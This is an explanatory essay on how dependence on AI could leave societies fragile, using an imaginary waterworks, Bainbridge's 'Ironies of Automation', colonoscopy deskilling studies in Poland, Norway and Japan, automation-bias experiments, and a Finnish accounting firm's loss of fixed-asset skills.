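# Civilisational fragility from dependence on AI: lost skills, overloaded infrastructure and the breakdown of law

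## What would make a civilisation fragile because it depends on AI?

Modern societies run their water, power, food distribution and courts partly on automated systems, and they are handing more of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on AI risk worry that, after a generation of this, a society could lose the ability to manage without AI. People would forget how to do the jobs they had handed over, their successors would never learn, and the tools and stocks needed to do the work by hand would be gone. If a failure or an attack then took the automated systems away, the society would no longer be able to feed, heat and govern itself. The worst outcome these writers fear is collapse, which here means a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of a society's ability to provide essential goods and public order. No society has yet depended on AI in this way and then lost it, so most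 of the evidence comes from earlier automation and from ordinary disasters.

### Use, dependence and fragility

For example, an imaginary waterworks draws water from a river, adds chemicals that make the dirt clump together, filters the water, disinfects it with chlorine and pumps it to a tank on a hill above a town. Twenty years ago, operators set the doses and controlled the pumps by hand. Today an AI system does both, and the operators watch screens.

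People depend on an AI system when nobody can carry on an essential function without it, even at lower quality. If the operators could switch the system off tomorrow and still supply water, perhaps with more staff and cloudier water, the town only uses AI. The amount of work the software does on a normal day is a poor guide to dependence. One plant may leave 99% of its decisions to software and still be able to run without it, while another may use software only to set the chlorine dose and be unable to run without it.

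An operator who set doses by hand for ten years and then stopped will get worse at it, which is called skill erosion, or deskilling. A recruit who joined after the changeover has never set a dose, and her case is a failure to learn. A refresher course may revive the experienced operator's skill, but the recruit would have to learn it from scratch. Some of what the experienced operator knows, such as how the river looks the day before the filters clog, is also tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and pass on in person, and which written instructions capture only in part.

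A manual fallback is a tested way for people to keep a function going without the automated system. At a waterworks, this would require hand-operated valves, test kits, enough people on call, and regular drills in running the plant with the computer off. Without the drills, the plant hardly has a fallback, because valves that nobody has turned for fifteen years may have seized.

A system can be reliable, meaning it seldom fails, and still be fragile, meaning rare or unexpected shocks tend to do it disproportionate damage. In an invented example, a water plant run by hand stops ten times a year for an hour each time, or ten hours a year. Run by AI, it stops once in forty years, but for 200 hours, because nobody on site can restart it. That averages five hours a year, half the downtime. But the plant's storage tank holds only one day's water. This was enough to cover every one-hour stop, so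 the taps never ran dry when people ran the plant. With AI running it, they run dry once in forty years for a little over a week, and before that happens the managers may be reassured by decades of excellent figures.

If forty towns run their waterworks on the same AI service, one faulty update can stop all forty at once. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or weakness. If the hospital and the fire brigade then stop for lack of water, the failure has become a cascade. A region is over-leveraged when it places more essential functions on a shared system than its spare capacity and backups could carry. For example, water, electricity and ambulance dispatch might all run on one service when the region has enough generators, tankers and staff to replace only one of them. The fragile world hypothesis is the conjecture that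 technological progress tends to push whole civilisations into such a position.

### The argument in five links

The case for collapse is a chain, and each link can break.

1. People delegate essential work to AI. The waterworks does so because the system costs less and doses more accurately. The link breaks where operators go on making the decisions and treat the AI's output as advice, or where a regulator reserves certain steps for them.

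2. Skills and backups lapse. Operators retire, a budget round ends the drills, the test kits expire. Regular practice breaks this link. So does a task simple enough for people to relearn from a manual before the tank runs out.

3. A shock removes the system for longer than a few hours. The cause might be a cyberattack, a war, a solar storm, a supplier's bankruptcy or a bad update. A plant that can run the software on its own computers, or that keeps a second controller from an unrelated supplier, may hardly notice.

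4. Essential services fail. Losing the controller is not yet losing the water: there is the tank, there are tankers and bottles, and people can boil what comes out of the river. If stocks and improvisation outlast the repair, the chain ends here.

5. Law gives way. The rule of law is a condition in which known rules bind both officials and citizens, and working courts and police apply them. A dry town has to ration. If people queue and share, and if the police still turn up for work, the town has an emergency on its hands but not a breakdown of order.

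A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than it sounds when told as a story. If each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% per link, the figure would be about a third. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the arithmetic shows only how much the result depends on them.

The full chain is more likely than it would be if its links were independent, though, because they share causes. Plants that delegate are more likely than others to cancel the drills, since budget pressure leads utilities to do both. The town's risk also adds up over time. A shock with a 1% chance of happening in any one year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

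A civilisation is harder to bring down than a single town, because a town that runs out of water has neighbours who can send tankers and operators. To threaten a civilisation, a shock would have to hit so many places or services at once that nobody had help to spare. So the extent to which systems depend on the same things matters as much to the argument as the loss of skill.

The chain does not require an AI system that is hostile or misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of the system, and systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into society and can arise without any single system behaving badly. Dependence is a systemic risk. The shock could come from an attacker, a misaligned system or a flood in a data centre. Making AI more trustworthy therefore does not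 by itself break the chain. A better system fails less often, but it also gives people better reasons to delegate to it and to neglect the manual equipment they would need if it failed.

### A story from 1909 and a paper from 1983

The idea is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, light, food and conversation. The last part of the story goes through the links almost in order. The authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds because such visits have gone out of fashion. Nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole. The people who did left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. Faults appear in the music, the fruit and the bath water, and people complain, then get used to them.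 When the beds fail, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People talk of "provisional dictatorship", and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Then communications fail all over the world at once, and the light and air fail after them.

Forster's story is not evidence, but he saw two things that a bare statement of the chain leaves out. The door of his heroine's cell still opens after everything else has begun to fail, because it turns on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. People are also living on the surface, outside the Machine, so humanity survives the end of the civilisation.

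The standard account of how skills lapse is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains that an irony in her sense is a solution that makes the problem bigger. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they know how to automate. They leave the rest to the operator, and this tends to include abnormal situations, which are the hardest. Meanwhile, automation has removed the routine work on which the operator used to practise.

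Bainbridge applies this to physical skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When he takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the plant needs more skill than usual. The automation may also have hidden the problem from him by compensating for it. At the waterworks, the controller might respond to a slowly clogging filter by driving the pumps harder, until it reached its limit and handed over a plant that was already out of control.

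Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge argues that people recall what they use often, and that they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom cannot replace. Watching the process does not keep them ready either. She cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help, because people copy down readings without taking them in.

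Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. This is her most relevant point for a society that automates over decades, because a changeover can look safe for twenty years and become unsafe when the veterans retire. She suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if managers find that laughable, practise on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

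Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies of operators; she ran no experiment for it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to its questions in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields, because they thought society had become highly dependent on complex technology. Her reasoning about supervision carries over rather well to AI. She asked how a person can check a computer that was installed because human judgement was not good enough, and called the task impossible. That describes a clerk reviewing the work of a capable AI system better than it describes most plant operators of 1983. A personal blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her paper to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. It is less certain how well her reasoning about abnormal cases carries over. The automation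 she described handed those cases back to people. An AI system that also copes with most of them will call on people less often, so operators will face fewer emergencies but have even less practice for those that remain.

### Enfeeblement

Writers on AI risk call the loss of human abilities across a society enfeeblement, which Grey and Segerie define as the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI. It results from many small decisions to delegate, each sensible on its own. As people's abilities fade, they rely on AI more, which weakens their abilities further. They may also lose the judgement to notice when the AI's advice is wrong. Competition pushes organisations into the same pattern. The imaginary waterworks shows how sensible decisions can add up to harm. A plant that cuts its manual shifts can still borrow operators from the next town in an emergency,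 but not once every town has made the same cut.

Grey and Segerie also argue that a society could pass a threshold beyond which going back becomes practically impossible. They do not say where that threshold lies or how anyone would recognise it. Their example of a skill already lost, the effect of satellite navigation on people's sense of space, is modest. In a footnote, they call the probability of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers extremely low; enfeeblement may be a serious harm without leading to such a collapse.

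Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an artificial general intelligence that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks and acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that people would hand over their decisions because deciding for themselves would bring worse results, and that institutions would come to resist human decisions for the same reason. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian runs the affairs of an adult whom a court has found incapable. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one, and Krook takes this as a hint that humanity, too, might need a long time to recover its skills. The analogy is only weak evidence for how long that recovery would take.

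He writes of "de-skilling" and fears the loss of autonomy, which leaves people worse off even if the Machine never stops. He therefore gives a reason to expect people to delegate decisions and let their skills lapse, but he doesn't address the later links in the argument about collapse. His reasoning also has a gap that matters to the waterworks. The claim that deciding for oneself is illogical whenever the AI decides better counts only today's result. An operator who doses the water for an hour each shift, slightly less well than the machine would, also stays in practice in case the machine fails. Whether that practice justifies the slightly worse dosing depends on how likely the machine is to fail and on what happens to the town if nobody can take over.

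### What technology experts expect

A survey from Elon University offers weak evidence that people will delegate more to AI. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) asked technology experts between December 2025 and February 2026 what role they expected AI to play. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this within ten to twenty. When asked how many human activities and decisions AI would by then "influence, guide or control", 56% chose most or nearly all. Respondents were split on how well most people would adjust: 45% expected little or no resilience, and 53% expected people to be somewhat or very resilient. One respondent, Roger Spitz, wrote that the danger may lie in relying on systems that people do not understand, which he calls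 "superstupidity".

Anderson and Rainie state that their respondents are not a random sample. They invited more than 4,000 people, of whom 386 answered at least part of the questionnaire, and people with strong views about AI may well have been more likely to answer. The wording also covers both tools that influence a decision, such as a route planner, and tools that control one, such as an automatic chlorine doser. Both would count towards the 56%, so the figure does not distinguish use from dependence. The multiple-choice questions did not cover whether anyone would keep a way of doing the work by hand.

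## Do people lose skills when AI does their work?

The case for collapse rests on the assumption that people get worse at the work they hand over to machines. Researchers have tested this on doctors, pilots, drivers, pupils and programmers. Writers often report all the results as "deskilling", but the studies concern three different effects, and each needs its own kind of test.

To show skill erosion, a researcher has to measure the same people before they start using AI and again after a period of use, with the AI off. To show failure to learn, the researcher compares beginners who practised with AI against beginners who practised without it, testing both groups without AI. Misplaced trust can occur without any loss of ability. An operator at the imaginary waterworks may know the right chlorine dose and still approve a wrong one because the computer proposed it. Psychologists call this automation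 bias and test for it by leaving the machine on and having it make mistakes.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

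Four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. After that, doctors examined patients with or without it, depending on the date of the appointment. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the data are compatible with a much smaller or considerably larger drop. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

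However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors were therefore busier, and they may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas to find. Doctors search for adenomas as they withdraw the camera, and busy doctors may withdraw it faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times.

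The examinations done with AI add to this doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 cases, compared with 28.4% when they worked without AI a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a warning that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, if using AI had already weakened the doctors in the unassisted comparison group. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

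The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a group that has just had an unusually good three months will usually have a more ordinary three months next. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility, which is called regression to the mean.

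The study's secondary measures are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggests. The paper points out that these measures did not fall significantly, and calls this difficult to square with a genuine loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

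Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills would hardly have changed by themselves over that period, and the same reasoning counts against rapid erosion from using AI. Their own explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor in the habit of waiting for the computer to mark the screen can presumably drop that habit faster than she could relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

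Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, suggest that the doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only where hospitals do not preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, is less careful. It mentions the random assignment of patients and then presents the drop as an effect of AI. The assignment decided only which patients had AI after the changeover, and the drop comes from a before-and-after comparison that was not randomised.

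Even at face value, the Polish result falls far short of dependence. The doctors did their job less well, which could mean a missed cancer for some patients, but they still found adenomas in more than a fifth of the people they examined.

### The same question in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two papers do not come from rival groups. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each of three phases, first without AI, then with it, then after it was removed. The study used a slightly different measure from the Polish one, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because doctors can record this without waiting for a laboratory.

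The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, so their rate barely changed. The seven inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, that last figure is about the same as the first, so AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they showed neither a loss nor a lasting gain afterwards.

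Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may fade after the AI is gone. This would be fairly good news for a society that loses its AI suddenly, although the first weeks might still be bad. Another possibility is that the Norwegian veterans never relied on the system, so losing it made little difference to them. It did not improve their detection rate, and some of the endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

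The two results are also closer than they appear from the headlines. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A drop of two to five points, which is in the lower part of the Polish range, would fit both studies. Three of the seven beginners did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase, too few to detect a modest change.

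*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study that followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more continued to improve, and the others stayed at the same level. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. That seems too strong, because all the doctors worked at one centre and the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unconnected with AI, and this could have hidden some loss of skill. Still, a large and rapid loss would have been hard to miss.

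### Pilots and drivers

Older kinds of automation have had longer to erode people's skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up better than the thinking tasks that go with it, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade. However, in the reply to their critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) for the claim that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skill.

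*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, also cites research in which well-practised physical routines decay slowly and loosely learned knowledge decays quickly. If thinking skills do fade faster than manual ones, that matters for AI, which takes over more of the thinking than an autopilot does. But airline pilots are unusual because they train in simulators throughout their careers and have to pass regular checks, so evidence from them shows what happens to skills in a profession that tries to maintain them.

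The usual reference on drivers is Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. According to *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review of research on mental outsourcing, people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse on tests of spatial memory, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.22. Correlations that small account for only 4 or 5% of the differences between people. Causation could also run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore tested people again later, and those who used it more had declined more steeply. This is better evidence that skills erode, but it is still weaker than an experiment because the drivers chose how much to use satellite navigation. A lower score on a memory test also doesn't show whether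 these drivers could find their way with a paper map.

### Pupils and programmers

The evidence that beginners fail to learn is stronger, because researchers can assign AI to beginners at random. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, while they practised mathematics. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that pupils with unrestricted access did better during practice than pupils who never had the AI, but worse afterwards without it. Their exam scores were 17% lower after four 90-minute sessions, according to *The enrichment paradox*.

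The pupils learned less mathematics than they would have by struggling through the exercises. Writers sometimes list this result as deskilling, although the pupils did not lose any mathematics they already knew. Anyone who looked only at the practice sessions would have concluded that the AI was helping.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for fraction problems. In its second experiment, 308 participants had an AI assistant during a learning phase and 277 did not. Participants with the assistant performed better while they had it, but after it was removed they solved 71% of the last three problems, a lower share than the control group. They also skipped more problems, which would suggest that they gave up sooner, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test immediately followed the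 practice, so the experiment does not show how long the disadvantage lasts.

An experiment with programmers comes closer to working life. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic had 52 programmers work with a library, or package of ready-made code, that was new to them, and gave AI assistance to some of them, chosen at random. *Brainrot* reports that those with AI afterwards understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and that they had not worked significantly faster. Debugging, or finding and fixing faults, is the skill people would need most if the AI broke down. The programmers who used the AI passively did worst, but they chose how to use it, and those who let it do everything may have been less interested in the library to begin with.

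The same problem affects a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026). Wu and colleagues tested people before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help, and varied what each request cost. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, while those who worked harder on the puzzles by themselves improved more. Weaker solvers probably ask more, though the researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that estimates each person's starting ability separately. They also found that judging people by their results with AI led to overestimates of what they could do without it. A manager at the waterworks who judged new recruits by the plant's daily figures would overestimate their skills in the same way.

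Not every experiment finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that Karny and colleagues (2024) saw people do better with AI and detected no loss of skill afterwards, but no learning either. A widely quoted study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is weak evidence about skill in either direction. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over four months. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and those who then switched to writing unaided remained less engaged. *Cognitive Debt* treats this as an early sign of lasting harm but acknowledges that the sample is small. Weaker brain signals during an essay may simply mean that the writer is doing less work, so a test of writing ability would be needed to show whether skill was lost.

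### Trusting a machine that is wrong

Automation bias has been easier to demonstrate than the erosion of skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

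People can also miss things because an AI didn't flag them. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Training in AI literacy does not seem to be enough to stop people from being misled by AI errors. Forty-four doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course worked through six cases with access to a language model's advice. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. As Sánchez notes, the study had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

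People also follow wrong advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People can also trust a machine too little. In a trial with fifty doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, which is no real difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Researchers have not established why the doctors gained so little, but some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

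None of these experiments shows a loss of ability, because the radiologists could still read mammograms well when the computer did not mislead them. That deferring to the computer erodes skill over time is a hypothesis. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of deference may be reasonable but that repeated deference takes away the practice that maintains the skill.

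In the argument about collapse, misplaced trust matters mainly while the AI system is still running. An attacker who quietly corrupts a water plant's chlorine controller, instead of switching it off, can count on the operators to approve some of the bad doses. If the controller stops working, the operators have no output to trust, and safe water then depends on whether they can do the dosing themselves.

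### When AI teaches

In some of these studies, AI taught people skills or at least did no harm. Bastani and colleagues had a second version of their GPT-4 assistant, a tutor that gave hints but not answers. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the tutor removed the decline in exam scores entirely, while *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that it removed most of it. Either way, pupils with the tutor did roughly as well as they would have without AI, so it prevented harm but did not improve their maths.

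In the Japanese colonoscopy study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unassisted work. Weaker doctors did not improve, although they had more to learn. The study had no comparison group that never used AI and could show how fast the stronger doctors would have improved anyway. In Norway, beginners' detection rate rose while the AI was on, but they did not keep the gain. Seeing the AI's answers on screen a few hundred times apparently taught them little.

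Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice website that did not police AI use. He distinguishes programmers who use AI to replace practice from those who use it to get more out of practice. Their work on the website can look identical, but the difference should show in supervised, in-person contests without AI. Yao finds patterns consistent with the second group reaching these contests while the first does not. The data are observational, and people who reach an international contest are not typical learners.

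*Brainrot* reports that in a trial with almost 1,000 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, those who had AI did better at unfamiliar data science tasks than those who did not. This doesn't show whether they learned the skills, because they were using AI when they did the tasks. If AI had taught them, they would still do better after losing access to it.

AI therefore seems to harm learning least when it withholds the answer and the learner keeps reasoning. People have a reason to use it this way when they face an examination without AI. A commercial assistant has to be set up to withhold answers, and a worker with a deadline has little reason to ask for hints when a finished answer is available. Schools can require this kind of use more easily than employers, who have to pay for the slower work.

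### From a few months to a generation

The studies are short compared with the period that matters. Bastani's pupils used GPT-4 for a total of six hours, Budzyń's comparison covers three months on each side, and even the Japanese study lasted only three years. None of them measured how long people whose skill had declined took to recover it after returning to their old work. This is perhaps the most important missing number for the argument about collapse, because the harm depends on whether people can relearn the skill before supplies run out. If relearning takes two weeks, the loss is a nuisance for a town with a month's supplies but a disaster for one with a single day's.

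The experienced doctors in these studies all trained before AI arrived, so the studies provide some evidence about skill loss in the present workforce but almost none about its successors. As the present workforce retires over a generation, the outcome will depend on what beginners learn. The experiments on beginners provide better evidence about this, but they cover only a few hours of mathematics or programming, and doing 17% worse in an exam is very different from being unable to run a waterworks. Teachers and employers would also have decades to notice the problem and change how they train people. However, the participants generally had ordinary practice before the experiment, between sessions or on days without AI. People who grew up delegating all such work to AI would have had none, so the studies could understate the effect as easily as exaggerate it.

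Failure to learn is also harder to notice. *AI as Teammate* describes skill erosion as the most visible kind of harm and, in principle, the easiest to repair. Earlier assessments show what the person could once do, and the repair is to bring back the practice. A recruit who never learned has no earlier score to compare against. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) extends this point to whole economies. The data that governments and companies collect on AI show how people use the skills they already have, but contain far less about whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

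*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which researchers would give teams an AI checking tool at different times, in random order, and regularly test everyone with it switched off. Because some teams would still be waiting for the tool, researchers could separate its effect from changes in workload or in the cases themselves, which the Polish study could not do. They could also give some teams a training programme to see whether it replaces the lost practice. But every team would eventually get the tool, so to learn what happens after twenty or thirty years, someone would have to fund a comparison group that works without AI for that long.

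## How does a profession or a country forget work it still needs?

If one operator forgets how to do a job, the problem is small as long as a colleague remembers. An institution loses an ability only when nobody in it can do the work or teach it. This can happen even if the institution pays for training and has put someone in charge of preserving the knowledge.

### The accountants who lost their software

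*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a loss at a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units did the accounting for other businesses, including energy companies with large and complicated plant. The researchers were studying how automation affects accountants in general when they found out by accident that some of the accountants there were struggling with part of their job.

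That part was fixed-asset accounting. A company that buys a turbine spreads the cost over the years it uses the machine, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish companies may report one depreciation figure in their accounts and another to the tax office, so somebody has to track the difference every year. If nobody does, the books stop matching, and it is hard to find where the mismatch began. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

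In 2008, the firm bought a program for this task. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It hardly ever made a mistake. Its vendor updated it when the law changed, offered training, and built in a function that showed how the program had reached its figures. The firm also assigned one accountant to attend the training and teach the others.

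Over the next seven years, the accountants gave up most of the habits that had kept them competent. They rarely opened the function that explained the calculations. One of them, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the program already handled the tasks it covered. They also sent reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office queried an item, another accountant, Mary, pasted the program's suggested answer into her reply.

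In 2015, managers simplified the firm's computer systems by replacing the program with a general one that had no functions for fixed assets. They didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old one. The accountant in charge of training disliked the decision and left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had done this automatically and the accountants did not know it was now their job. The firm had to call in the program's vendor, whose consultants traced the missing figures and produced correct reports.

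### From reliance to unnoticed loss

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors explain the loss with a pattern that systems theorists call "shifting the burden". Fixed-asset accounting is tiresome. Accountants can make it easier by practising, which takes years, or by handing it to a program, which helps at once. The program works, so they come to assume all is well and pay less attention to what it does, and their skill declines. The task is then harder to do by hand than before, which makes the program more attractive still. Nobody notices the decline because nobody needs the skill while the program is running.

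Managers contributed to a second loop. The program saved time and prevented errors, so they saw no reason to make the training compulsory or to test what the accountants knew. This gave the accountants even less reason to keep up their knowledge. John, their team leader, recalled that nobody had recognised the danger while the program was in use.

The program's ability to explain its output seems to have made things worse. The accountants could relax because an explanation was always available, so they seldom read one. People often propose explanations as protection against blind reliance on AI, but explanations protect only users who read them.

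"Skill erosion" describes only part of the result. Sue, a veteran, had mastered the work and then lost the skill. Amy and Mary had joined around the time the program arrived and never learned the difficult cases, so they had mostly failed to gain the skill in the first place.

The firm did recover. The accountants could still open old client records in the discarded program, and they worked backwards from the figures to the method. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on sample cases, made outside courses compulsory, and had the accountants write instructions for their successors. By mid-2017, around two years after the decision to drop the program, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but expected the whole team to understand the work.

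This is a single case, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers relied on interviewees' memories; nobody had tested their skills before, during or after. The length of the exposure is also uncertain, since the earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) puts it at more than ten years. That paper also notes that studies of other business software disagree, with some finding no loss of skill. The program was far simpler than current AI. But the loop requires only a reliable system that does the whole task, and a capable AI system would meet both conditions for many more kinds of work.

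The recovery is harder to generalise, because the firm could call the vendor, the head of the unit was an expert in fixed assets, and other people were still teaching the subject. If every accounting firm in the country had used the same program and the vendor had gone bankrupt, recovery might have taken more than two years.

### A profession with no beginners

A profession can lose its knowledge without any of its members forgetting anything, if those who retire are not replaced. If 1,000 waterworks operators have forty-year careers and are spread evenly by age, 25 retire and 25 start each year. If hiring stops, 500 operators will remain after twenty years, and their average experience will have risen from twenty years to thirty. The profession will look more expert than before, but its last members will retire within another twenty years. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*,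 uses the term "capability masking" for a related illusion, in which an organisation's AI produces such plausible work that managers think they have replaced the human ability behind it. He offers an argument but no new data.

COBOL, a programming language about sixty years old in 2020, is the usual example of a skill that few beginners now learn. According to a commentary from RAND, a research organisation, introductory courses rarely teach it, although many government systems depend on it. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans filed unprecedented numbers of unemployment claims, including 6.6 million in the week ending 4 April 2020, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. New Jersey's benefits system was forty years old, and Governor Phil Murphy appealed for people who knew COBOL. RAND describes states calling programmers out of retirement to keep payments going.

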